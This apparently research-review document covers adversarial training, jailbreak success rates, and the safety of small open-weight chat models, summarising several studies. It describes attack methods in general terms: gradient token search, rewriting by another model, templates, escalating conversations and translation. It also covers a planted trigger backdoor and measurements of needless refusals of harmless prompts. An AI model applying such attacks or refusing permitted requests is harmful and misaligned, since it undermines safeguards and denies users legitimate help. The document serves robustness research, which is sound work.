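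A simpler experiment supports the idea. Zhang and colleagues split prompts from Aegis into those that a model already refused and those that it answered unsafely, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on the prompts answered unsafely produced lower attack success rates than training on those already refused. Since the refusals were identical, the choice of prompts must have caused the difference in attack success. Shi and colleagues similarly found that EASE worked better with prompts that had succeeded against the model than with random ones.

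Choosing the examples with the longest answers worked badly. Even with Aegis, it left Llama 3 with an attack success rate of 53.7%, compared with 7.5% for randomly chosen examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, so a longer answer doesn't strengthen the refusal.

They also varied the amount of safety data while fine-tuning on arithmetic problems. Larger amounts of random BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data made them much safer, but a larger amount sometimes raised the attack success rate again, possibly because the examples covered too few kinds of risk. False refusals generally rose when safety improved.

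All these models already had whatever safety tuning their developers gave them, so the percentages do not carry over to a base model learning to refuse for the first time. They are still a reason to check the safety examples by hand, which is cheap at this scale. At 5 minutes each, one person could read all 100 in a little over eight hours, for about $170 at the invented wage.

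## Adversarial training at different model sizes

Adversarial training takes far more compute than ordinary safety fine-tuning because the developer has to search for new attack prompts in every round. In experiments on text classifiers, larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones to learn to resist attacks, but they used more compute. Attackers kept the advantage at every model size. Adversarial training made three small chat models much safer on average, but it hardly helped against attacks spread over several messages.

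### The training loop and the cost of searching

Microsoft's red team looked for weaknesses partly by hand. In automated adversarial training, a program alters a batch of prompts in each round to make the current model fail. The developer pairs the altered prompts with safe answers, adds them to a growing pool, and trains the model on a mixture of the pool and ordinary examples. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) explains that the ordinary examples are necessary because a model trained only on attacks forgets its original task.

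A common kind of search adds a short string of tokens to the prompt and improves the string step by step. At each step, the program uses the model's gradients (which show how a small change in the input would affect the output) to shortlist replacement tokens. It then tries many altered strings and keeps the best one. Every trial takes a forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate the main cost of one step as

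$$C_{\text{step}} \approx (128 + 3)\times 2NL$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $L$ is the length of the text in tokens, and $2NL$ is the compute for one forward pass. The program tries 128 strings per step, and the 3 allows for computing the gradient. Training on the same text takes about $6NL$, or three forward passes, so one search step takes about 44 times as much compute as training on the result.

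A search also takes many steps. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked 200 examples in each round and then trained on 1,000, some attacked and some ordinary. They lengthened the search from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 in the late ones, because short searches stopped finding failures as the model improved. If every search ran its full length, searching took about 70 times as much compute as training in a round with 8-step searches, and about 560 times as much in a round with 64-step searches.

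### Cheaper ways to search

Gradient search is expensive because text is made of separate tokens, and the program has to try replacements to see which one works. A model's internal activations are ordinary numbers that can change by any amount. A developer can therefore leave the prompt alone and disturb the activations directly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_{\text{safe}})}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} -\log \pi_\theta\big(y_{\text{safe}}\mid h(x)+\delta\big)\right]$$

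In this objective, $h(x)$ is the activations that prompt $x$ produces at some layer, and $\delta$ is a perturbation no larger than $\epsilon$. The inner search looks for the perturbation that makes the safe answer least probable, and training then raises the probability of the safe answer under that perturbation. The gradient gives the direction of the perturbation, so each step needs only one forward and one backward pass, with no candidates to test.

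The table applies both cost estimates to a text of 100 tokens.

| Operations per search step | 0.5B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search over tokens | $1.3\times10^{13}$ | $1.0\times10^{14}$ |
| Disturbing the activations | $3.0\times10^{11}$ | $2.4\times10^{12}$ |

With 10 such steps on each of 200 examples, the search would take only about twice as much compute as training on 1,000 examples. But there may be no real prompt that produces the disturbed activations, so a developer still has to test whether the protection works against actual text.

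Trying random strings also takes much less compute per attempt than gradient search, but training on them gave poor protection against gradient search. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the data that Howe and colleagues released. Training on random strings did not bring the success rate of gradient search down to 10% at any model size, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

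Another shortcut is to select prompts from an existing collection instead of creating them, as Shi and colleagues did for EASE.

### Size without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues used two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia has ten models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same 300 billion or so tokens, which makes it unusually good for studying the effects of size. The Qwen2.5 models they used range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

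They turned these models into classifiers for six tasks. Two were ordinary language tasks, spotting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. In two others, the model had to pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two assistant replies. In the last two, it had to judge whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer. They used only the first four tasks for Qwen2.5. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify a text it had previously classified correctly, so no judge had to decide whether an answer was harmful.

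Before any adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others, so developers cannot rely on size for protection. On film reviews, gradient search fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was comparing word lengths. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

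### Fewer examples but more compute

During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attack examples to reach a given level of resistance, but each example took more compute to find and train on, and total compute was higher.

Canale measured both effects for Pythia on the spam task, using eight models from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each model, Canale found the compute that brought the ASR of gradient search down to 10% without much loss of accuracy on ordinary text. That compute grew as $N^{0.60}$, and the number of training examples fell as $N^{-0.42}$. The two exponents are consistent, because if compute per example grew in proportion to $N$, total compute would grow as $N^{0.58}$.

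The slopes give the following comparison between a model with 100 million parameters and one with 1 billion.

| | Change from 100M to 1B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | × 10 | – |
| Compute for adversarial training | × 4.0 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Training examples needed | × 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.49 |

If the smaller model needs 10,000 examples, the larger one needs about 3,800, but training it takes four times as much compute. Howe and colleagues therefore call larger models less compute-efficient, while Canale concludes that scaling helps, because adversarial training takes a smaller share of the larger model's total compute. The share fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. At the GPU speed assumed in the earlier cost estimates, adversarial training would take about two minutes for the smallest model and an hour for the largest.

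The slope is less certain than its interval suggests. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5 to spend similar compute at each size. The attacks grew stronger more slowly for the small models. Canale expects that this made the small models seem to need more compute than they do, which would make the slope too low. Among the four smallest models, which were all trained for the same number of rounds, the slope was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. Three other tasks gave slopes between 0.35 and 0.49.

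A second experiment by Canale avoids this problem by using the same training recipe for Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The training taught them to avoid risky answers to two-choice questions about topics such as seeking power. Again, the larger models needed fewer examples. From 7 billion parameters upwards, the number needed fell roughly as $N^{-0.41}$. If refusals followed the same slope, an 8B model would need about 2.4 times as many safety examples as a 70B model, although the interval runs from 1.1 to 3.8 times. The direction matches Meta's finding that its 8B model needed a larger share of safety data, but Canale did not train the models to refuse anything.

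### Attack compute against defence compute

An attacker can answer more adversarial training with a longer search. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs for a fixed success rate, such as 2%, as the defender trains for longer. On logarithmic scales the result is close to a straight line, so the relation is roughly

$$A = k\,D^{\,s}$$

where $D$ is the compute spent on adversarial training, $A$ is the compute needed to attack one text, and $k$ and $s$ depend on the model and the task. With $s = 1$, a defender who doubles $D$ forces the attacker to double $A$. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every size. If $s$ were 0.7, for example, ten times as much adversarial training would make an attack only about five times as expensive. An attacker who also spent ten times as much would succeed more often than before.

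When models received adversarial training in the same proportion to their pretraining, larger models took more compute to attack, even after allowing for their size. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, defence could require less compute than attack for sufficiently large models. This would do little to help developers of small models, against which attackers have the greatest advantage.

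Gleave, one of the paper's co-authors, presented earlier results for Pythia alone, in which doubling the compute used for defence did double the compute needed for an attack. Even then, adversarial training took orders of magnitude more compute than an attack. The two amounts are not directly comparable, though, because the developer trains the model once, while $A$ is the compute needed to attack a single text. If training takes 10,000 times as much compute as one attack, attackers as a group will have used more than the developer after more than 10,000 separate attempts. They can avoid much of that by sharing prompts that work.

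### The compute needed to jailbreak Qwen2.5

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs directly on chat models, including Qwen2.5 at three sizes. They gave each attack up to ten steps on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and had Llama 3.1 8B judge the answers. The compute figures, in trillions of operations per request, are the average amount an attacker had used when half the requests had succeeded.

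| | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, gradient search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| Compute, rewriting by another language model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Compute, ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| ASR after ten steps, gradient search | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| ASR after ten steps, rewriting | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| ASR after ten steps, templates | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Gradient search needed 20 times as much compute against the 7B model as against the 0.5B model. Most of the increase comes from the model's size rather than better refusals. The 7B model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step against it takes about 14 times as much compute. The search also needed about 1.4 times as many steps against the 7B model as against the 0.5B model, and the same was true of the 3B model. Going from 3B to 7B therefore increased the compute needed for this attack only because the larger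 model takes more compute to run.

Increasing model size gave almost no protection against jailbreak templates, which still succeeded on 94% of requests at 7B. An attacker will normally choose the method that takes the least effort, so the heavy compute required for gradient search matters little while templates remain this effective.

The compute totals in the table are doubtful. Ehghaghi and colleagues include the judge in their formula, but given the judge's size and typical input length, one judgement would take about 32 trillion operations, more than the total reported for the template attack at any of the three sizes. The ratios between sizes are therefore rough, especially for the attacks that use less compute.

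All these attacks are cheap in absolute terms. A full run of gradient search on the 200 requests took 3 to 10 GPU-hours. That is roughly one to three minutes per request, or 3 to 10 cents at $2 an hour. Howe and colleagues point out that a hundredfold increase in cost means something very different for an attack that originally cost a cent than for one that cost $10,000. For these small models, it would raise the cost to at most $10 per request.

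### R2D2 on three small chat models

R2D2 is an adversarial training method for chat models from the team behind HarmBench. It trains the model to refuse a pool of attack prompts, which it keeps improving by gradient search during training. Wang and colleagues applied it to three small models with 500 million to 4 billion parameters. The models' average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 0.58 to 0.1, so models of this size can learn to resist many attacks. Three models are too few to show whether the smallest models benefit less.

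R2D2 brought almost no improvement against conversations that escalate gradually, likely because it trains on single prompts that contain a whole harmful request, while each message in such a conversation can look harmless. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE had a similar weakness after repeated manual red teaming.

Other results also suggest that protection depends on what the training covered. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the version of Qwen3-4B that Alibaba had retrained for safety with its guard model. Alibaba had used a fixed set of disguised requests in the retraining, and no gradient search. After retraining, the ASR of the rewriting attack fell from 98% to 75%, but that of gradient search rose from 36% to 67%.

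Canale tested an extreme case by planting a hidden behaviour in Qwen2.5 chat models. The models wrote a hostile sentence whenever a trigger appeared. When half of the safety examples contained the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. When none contained it, 4,096 examples removed the behaviour at only one of five sizes. The behaviour was stored in added weights that the safety training could counteract but not change, which may have made it unusually persistent.

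Small models may also be worse at transferring what they learn from adversarial training to new attacks. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against attack strings placed at the end of a text, then tested them with the strings placed 90% of the way through. On spam detection, even the smallest models kept their protection. On the harder task of judging harmlessness, the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model did not keep its protection, but larger models did.

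Later training can weaken resistance to attacks as well. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Ai2's 8B Tülu 3 model after each training stage. The attack success rate of gradient search was 31% after SFT, 52% after DPO and 54% after the final reinforcement learning stage. For template attacks, it rose from 50% to 67% and then 90% over the same stages. A developer who runs adversarial training before these stages would need to test the model again afterwards.

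### From classifiers to chat models

The classification results apply most directly to guard models such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which are classifiers themselves. They apply less directly to a chat model's refusals, because an attack on a chat model has to produce a usable harmful answer rather than just change a label, and a very small model may be unable to write one. The attacks were also short strings of tokens, not role play or long conversations.

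Unlike these classifiers, a chat model can lower its ASR by refusing anything unusual. Adversarial training did not reduce the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary text, and sometimes improved it, but accuracy on spam or film reviews does not show whether a chat model would make more false refusals. Judging harmlessness, the task closest to refusal, was also one of the hardest. Even without an attack, no classifier got more than 75% of those comparisons right.

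Howe and colleagues ran one test on chat models, applying gradient search to the chat versions of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They counted only harmful questions that a model had refused before the attack. Resistance increased steadily with size. They attribute this to the models' earlier safety training, since larger classifiers also learned more from each adversarial example. Alibaba has not said whether it gave every size the same safety data, so the trend could also come from differences in training. To settle the matter, researchers would need to adversarially train chat models of several sizes with one recipe and count false refusals.

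### Which developers use it

Howe and colleagues describe adversarial training as standard in the industry but do not name a company that uses it. In 2024, Gleave was still advising the leading developers to consider it.

Among developers of open-weight models, Microsoft comes closest to adversarial training that repeats an automated search for attacks after each round. It trains models in a break-fix cycle, but has reported an automated search for attack strings only as a test. Meta and NVIDIA have also trained models on adversarial prompts, but NVIDIA used a fixed collection instead of searching for new ones after each round.

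Compute is unlikely to stop developers from adversarially training small models. For a 4B model, a round with 200 prompts of 100 tokens and 64 search steps per prompt would take about an hour on one GPU at the assumed speed. Fine-tuning in practice has run roughly ten times slower than that, but even a ten-hour round would cost about $20.

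## Fifty-nine small models compared on harmful requests

The three small chat models that Wang and colleagues trained with R2D2 were among 59 that they compared. They tested the released version of each model, all with up to 5 billion parameters, on direct harmful requests and 11 kinds of attack. Models of similar size from different developers differed greatly in how often they gave harmful answers, while size had almost no correlation with the average attack success rate (ASR). One reason is that the smallest models often failed to follow an attack, which lowers their ASR even when they don't refuse.

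### Earlier tests of size

In an early study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 paid workers made almost 39,000 attempts to draw harmful answers out of Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The results suggested that larger models are harder to red-team if they are trained with RLHF, but models without RLHF showed no trend with size.

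That finding rests on a harmlessness score from a reward model. The other measure, the workers' rating of their own success, showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model. The harmlessness score favours the RLHF models, because they were trained to maximise a score of the same kind. Ganguli and colleagues also trained each RLHF model against a reward model of its own size, so the 52B model had a better reward model as well as more parameters. The workers' ratings were noisy. When other people re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, they often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

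Later benchmarks mostly left out small models. HarmBench (2024) covers 33 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues, who used HarmBench's classifier as their judge, counted only four models below 5 billion parameters in total across HarmBench and three other well-known benchmarks.

### How the comparison worked

The 59 models belong to 15 families and range from 135 million parameters to about 4 billion. Their developers released them between April 2023 and April 2025, so Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 are not among them. Qwen3-14B and StableLM-2-12B served as larger reference models.

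Each model received 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories ranging from fraud and malware to legal opinions and health advice. Twenty of the questions concern financial, legal, medical or government matters in which the main risk is unqualified advice, so some answers counted as harmful are less serious than instructions for burglary. Averaged over all models and prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.61 for government decisions and 0.18 for health advice. With five questions per category, only differences this large are reliable.

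Five of the 11 attacks use gradient search. Two others optimise long jailbreak templates using the model's output probabilities. The remaining four use templates written by people, rewriting by another language model, persuasion, and conversations that escalate gradually. The average ASR weights all 11 attacks and the direct request equally, so gradient attacks make up five-twelfths of the weight, although an ordinary user is unlikely to run one.

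The small number of questions matters less for comparing models than for comparing categories. Wang and colleagues repeated the direct-request test with five other datasets, including one of 520 prompts, and the same model families were strong or weak.

### Large differences at the same size

Of the 59 models, 36 (61.0%) had an average ASR above 40%, and 22 (37.3%) gave harmful answers to more than half of the direct requests. Four models had an average ASR between 40.1% and 40.5%, so a cutoff of 41% would lower the first percentage to 54%.

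Among models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the number of harmful answers to the 70 direct requests ranged from 6 for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 54 for MobileLLaMA 1.4B. Llama 3.2 1B gave 15, Gemma 3 1B gave 16, and the final chat version of TinyLlama 1.1B gave 50. The number also varied among TinyLlama's seven chat versions, which are all the same size, from 33 to 51.

Models whose developers describe safety training generally did well on direct requests. Google's five Gemma models gave 8 to 17 harmful answers each, and Microsoft's four Phi models gave 10 to 14. StableLM 2 Zephyr, whose developer trained it on general chat data, gave 43. A developer's documentation doesn't always predict how a model will respond, though. MiniCPM3-4B gave only 11 harmful answers, although its developer leaves it to users to check its output.

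Some models with a low direct ASR were still vulnerable to attack. The SimpleAdaptive attack, which combines an elaborate template with an optimised string of tokens, succeeded 83% to 87% of the time against the Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 models, but only 33% against Phi-4-mini.

### Direct requests by model size

The table compares models within six series. The last column averages the ASR over direct requests and the 11 attacks.

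| Series | Size | Harmful answers to 70 direct requests | Direct ASR | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 25 | 0.357 | 0.452 |
| | 1.7B | 17 | 0.243 | 0.504 |
| | 4B | 16 | 0.229 | 0.405 |
| | 14B | 14 | 0.200 | 0.406 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 9 | 0.129 | 0.405 |
| | 1.5B | 6 | 0.086 | 0.403 |
| | 3B | 10 | 0.143 | 0.432 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 15 | 0.214 | 0.291 |
| | 3B | 19 | 0.271 | 0.393 |
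| Gemma 3 | 270M | 9 | 0.129 | 0.201 |
| | 1B | 16 | 0.229 | 0.388 |
| SmolLM | 135M | 34 | 0.486 | 0.350 |
| | 360M | 48 | 0.686 | 0.512 |
| | 1.7B | 50 | 0.714 | 0.585 |
| StableLM-2 Chat | 1.6B | 53 | 0.757 | 0.680 |
| | 12B | 13 | 0.186 | 0.514 |

Many of these differences are too small to interpret. Llama 3.2 1B failed on 15 direct requests and the 3B model failed on 19. Even if those 19 included all 15 of the 1B model's failures, the models would differ on only four requests, and chance would make all four favor the same model one time in eight. The two StableLM-2 models differ by 40 questions, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance.

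The StableLM-2 gap is the strongest evidence in the table that a larger model refuses better, and Wang and colleagues interpret it that way. But they warn that models in one family can differ in undisclosed ways, including their safety training. StableLM 2 Zephyr has 1.6 billion parameters, the same as the smaller chat model in the table, but gave ten fewer harmful answers, so training alone can change this family's results. The 12B model's lead could come from its size, different training data, or both.

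SmolLM showed the opposite trend. The 1.7B model gave 16 more harmful answers than the 135M model, a gap of nearly three standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples. In SmolLM2, the next version, the counts were 33, 37 and 31 for the same three sizes, with no trend.

Attacks often narrowed or reversed the larger models' lead. SimpleAdaptive succeeded 96% of the time against Qwen3-14B and 41% of the time against Qwen3-0.6B. It also succeeded more often against StableLM-2 12B (94%) than against the 1.6B model (80%). An exception was an attack that evolves jailbreak templates, which succeeded 10% of the time against Qwen3-14B and 49% to 70% of the time against the three smaller Qwen3 models.

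### Size, ability and attack success

To look for patterns across all the models, Wang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. It orders the models by size and again by ASR, then measures how well the two orders match. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. A value of +1 means that larger models always have a higher ASR, −1 that they always have a lower one, and 0 that the two orders are unrelated.

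They ran 65 such tests, of which about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they corrected for multiple testing. An asterisk marks the correlations that remained significant. General ability is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects.

| ASR under | Model size | Training tokens | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | −0.21 | −0.49* | −0.71* |
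| A gradient attack (PEZ) | −0.17 | −0.52* | −0.60* |
| Evolving templates | +0.44* | −0.02 | +0.36* |
| SimpleAdaptive | +0.50* | +0.15 | +0.55* |
| Escalating conversations | +0.41* | +0.14 | +0.54* |
| All 12 kinds of prompt, average | +0.11 | −0.24 | −0.33 |

The correlation of +0.11 between size and average ASR combines two opposite tendencies. Larger models did slightly better on direct requests, though not significantly, and clearly worse against attacks that require the model to follow a long template or a conversation. Wang and colleagues attribute the second tendency to comprehension, since a model must understand an elaborate prompt to be misled by it. However, attacks that use persuasion or have another language model rewrite the request also produce readable prompts, and their success rates did not correlate significantly with size or ability. The pattern may therefore apply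 mainly to long or complicated prompts.

Two versions of Phi-3-mini are the same size, but one can read about 4,000 tokens at once and the other 128,000. Attacks with long prompts or several turns succeeded about 14 percentage points more often against the long-context version. This fits the comprehension explanation, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

Size could still have an effect even though the average correlation is near zero. With 59 independent models, the 95% interval around +0.11 would run from roughly −0.15 to +0.36. The true uncertainty is larger because models from the same family share much of their training, so they aren't independent. The range of sizes is also narrow, so the result provides little evidence about Meta's comparison of 8B and 70B models.

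The correlation of −0.71 between general ability and direct ASR is the strongest in the table. More capable models may recognise harmful requests better, or the developers with the resources to build capable models, such as Alibaba, Google, Meta and Microsoft, may do more safety tuning. Comparisons within a series, which keep the developer constant, give mixed results. Direct ASR fell across the three small Qwen3 models as MMLU scores rose from 45% to 77%. In SmolLM, it rose as MMLU scores rose from 28% to 40%, and in Qwen2.5 it barely changed. Differences between developers therefore probably account for much of the correlation.

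The MMLU scores come from developers' papers and model cards, which may not all use the same version of the test. SmolLM2 1.7B, for example, is listed at 19.3%, below the 25% that guessing would give on a test with four options per question. One wrong score has little effect on a rank correlation, but several could change it noticeably.

### The earlier study of 13 models

*Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) had already tested 13 small models and three with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It used five sets of direct harmful requests and five attacks, with Llama Guard 3 8B as the judge. Five of these models also appear in the table above.

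| | Direct ASR, Yi and colleagues | Direct ASR, Wang and colleagues | Average ASR under attack, Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.079 | 0.129 | 0.343 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.008 | 0.143 | 0.504 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.020 | 0.214 | 0.074 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.047 | 0.271 | 0.235 |

The direct rates are far lower in Yi and colleagues' study, up to 18 times lower for Qwen2.5 3B. The two studies used different questions and judges, so their ASRs cannot be compared directly. They agree better on which model families are weak. TinyLlama had the highest direct ASR of the 13 small models, at 0.638.

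Yi and colleagues conclude that safety tends to get worse as models shrink and that attacks make this trend clearer, but their figures give little support to the second claim. In both series in the table, the larger models were easier to attack. The rank correlation between size and average ASR under attack, calculated from their full results, is about +0.1 for the 13 small models and about −0.1 with the three larger ones included. For direct requests, it is about −0.4 among the small models, which could be chance with so few models. Both studies are therefore compatible with a modest benefit of size on direct requests and no clear benefit under attack.

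### Failing to refuse and failing to understand

A low ASR can come from useless answers as well as from refusals. If $r$ is the share of harmful prompts that it refuses, and $u$ is the share of the remaining prompts that get a usable harmful answer, then

$$\text{ASR} = (1-r)\,u$$

Suppose a 0.5B model refuses 20% of prompts and gives usable harmful answers to 40% of the rest. A 4B model refuses 60% and gives usable harmful answers to 80% of the rest. Both have an ASR of 32%, although the larger model refuses three times as often. If larger models both refuse more often and write better answers, the two effects on the ASR can cancel out, and a developer can learn little about either from a flat trend.

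MobiLlama 0.5B looks safe against complicated attacks because it is not capable enough to follow them. It was weak at refusing direct requests, giving harmful answers to 37 of the 70. Yet escalating conversations succeeded against it only 1.4% of the time, and evolving templates never did. Wang and colleagues used another language model to rate how relevant the answers were to the harmful goal. The model families that best resisted complicated attacks gave the least relevant answers, and their relevance dropped the most from direct requests to attacks, because these models could no longer follow what the attacker wanted.

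Yi and colleagues also found, by reading answers, that a model can have a low ASR without refusing. TinyLlama, which did worst on their direct requests, had an ASR of only 0.089 against an attack that hides a word in a picture made of text characters. It had written phrases unrelated to the prompt instead of refusing, and the judge counted them as harmless.

Translated requests can help separate the two kinds of failure. SmolLM 360M gave harmful answers to 69% of direct requests in English, 1% in Bengali and none in Swahili, most likely because it cannot write usable text in those two languages. For Gemma 3 270M, the rate was 13% in English but 34% in Chinese and 39% in Italian. It evidently understood many of the translated requests, and its refusals did not fully carry over from English, so testing it only in English would understate how often it gives harmful answers.

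Judges can also make the opposite mistake and treat a model's inability to answer as harm. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen3 chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions, then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models replied with little more than a single letter, and Llama Guard 3 8B labelled many of these replies unsafe.

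Before fine-tuning, the judge rated 6.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers as harmful. That figure was 35.8% for the fine-tuned version that did best on the multiple-choice science task and 7.0% for the version that did best on arithmetic. Much of the increase came from answers that could not help anyone do harm, so the harm scores alone overstate how much training on science questions weakened the model's refusals.

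In a study by Yi and colleagues, the same judge counted meaningless phrases as harmless. The direction of the error therefore depends on the kind of nonsense as well as on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared the judge's harm scores with those of a second classifier that only checks whether a model complied. The two agreed less for smaller models, perhaps because their answers are less coherent.

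They recommend reporting perplexity next to every safety score. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, so single letters and garbled sentences score high. This would not catch every useless answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Dolly's harmful answers had unusually low perplexity because the model kept repeating itself, with a repetition rate of about 0.8, compared with below 0.05 for the two larger reference models. Testers of small models need to check for repetition as well as perplexity, and ideally count refusals separately.

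A safety reminder in the prompt can only bring out refusals that a model has already learned, so adding one is another way to test for them. Wang and colleagues added instructions to answer responsibly, much as Mistral did with the system prompt for its first model. In the more resistant families, including Qwen and Gemma, the reminder cut the ASR to between 54% and 86% of its original value. It did little for the weaker families, and MobileLLaMA's ASR rose slightly.

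### Whether a DPO stage weakens refusals

Wang and colleagues also argue that a general-purpose DPO stage can make a model less safe than SFT alone. Their evidence comes from three pairs of models released by OpenBMB and H2O.ai. Each pair has one version from before DPO and one from after it.

| | Direct ASR, SFT only | Direct ASR, SFT and DPO | Average ASR, SFT only | Average ASR, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
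| MiniCPM 2B | 0.186 | 0.457 | 0.417 | 0.605 |
| Danube 1.8B | 0.614 | 0.600 | 0.533 | 0.627 |
| Danube2 1.8B | 0.414 | 0.514 | 0.557 | 0.627 |

The average ASR rose in all three pairs. Across 12 kinds of prompt, the version with DPO did worse in 30 of the 36 comparisons. The increase reached 10 percentage points in 18 comparisons, half of them from MiniCPM, so the effect is less consistent than the paper suggests when it gives an increase of 10 to 40 points in most cases. On direct requests, MiniCPM gave 19 more harmful answers after DPO, Danube2 gave seven more, and Danube gave one fewer.

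The proposed mechanism is plausible. If the preference data rewards helpfulness and contains few harmful requests, DPO can make refusals less likely without anyone intending it. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained with DPO often began with a refusal and then complied. But they compared finished models rather than running the training themselves, so the versions in a pair may differ in more than the DPO stage. A model that has become better at following instructions could also score worse because its harmful answers are more usable.

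Ai2's Tülu 3, whose preference data wasn't rated for harmlessness, also became easier to attack after DPO. This result and the three pairs make a reasonable case against DPO on preference data with little safety content. They are not evidence against DPO itself, which can include safety pairs, as Microsoft's did for Phi-3. A direct test would run DPO twice from the same SFT model, once with safety pairs and once without.

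### Quantisation

People who run small models on their own devices often use quantised versions. Yi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 1.5B with three quantised versions and found that quantisation did not clearly weaken resistance to attacks and sometimes slightly improved it. Wang and colleagues tested the same three methods across the Qwen2.5 series. Quantisation slightly lowered the ASR, with the largest reduction, 15.9%, from a method called AWQ. If that is a relative change, an average ASR of 0.41 would fall to about 0.35.

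They suggest that compression filters out noise that attacks exploit. But the improvement was largest against gradient attacks, so rounding the weights may instead make the gradients less useful to the attacker without making the model more likely to refuse. Both studies used Qwen2.5, and results may differ for other model families.

Unsafe models still gave harmful answers after quantisation. Wang and colleagues tested this by installing 4-bit versions of four models, including Llama 3.2 1B and TinyLlama, on an Android phone and typing in harmful requests by hand.

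## Needless refusals and harmful answers measured together

The comparison of 59 small models counted harmful answers but not needless refusals, so a model could score well by refusing almost everything. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both errors in 21 open-weight models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found almost no relation between the two error rates, although one unusual model strongly affects that result. The larger models in a family refused fewer harmless prompts than the smallest one, but they did not always give fewer harmful answers.

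### The audit of 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas took their prompts from four public test sets, including XSTest, which Microsoft had also used for Phi-3. OR-Bench has 80,359 harmless prompts that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. ToxiGen contains roughly 250,000 statements about 13 social groups, half of them toxic. BOLD adds 7,201 harmless prompts about people and professions. The models wrote about 7.1 million answers, and two judge models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, labelled them. The table shows the OR-Bench results as labelled by the Llama judge.

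| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% (about 8,900) | 0.30% (about 2) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% (about 640) | 0.16% (about 1) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | 0.26% (about 210) | 29.71% (about 195) |
| Falcon3 7B | 9.47% (about 7,600) | 0.00% (0) |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% (about 32,700) | 11.70% (about 77) |

Qwen2.5 7B did well on both measures, so a 7B model can refuse plain harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. Its low rate of harmful answers does not extend to jailbreaks, which often succeeded against smaller Qwen2.5 models. Airavata, an Indian model, refused far more harmless prompts than any other model and still gave many harmful answers.

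Across the models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.032. With 21 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to +0.41, so the audit does not rule out a moderate trade-off. Airavata also has a large influence on the result. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published OR-Bench rates is about −0.38, meaning that models with fewer needless refusals tended to give more harmful answers. Even that figure could be chance. (The paper's text counts 21 models, but its table of results has 22.)

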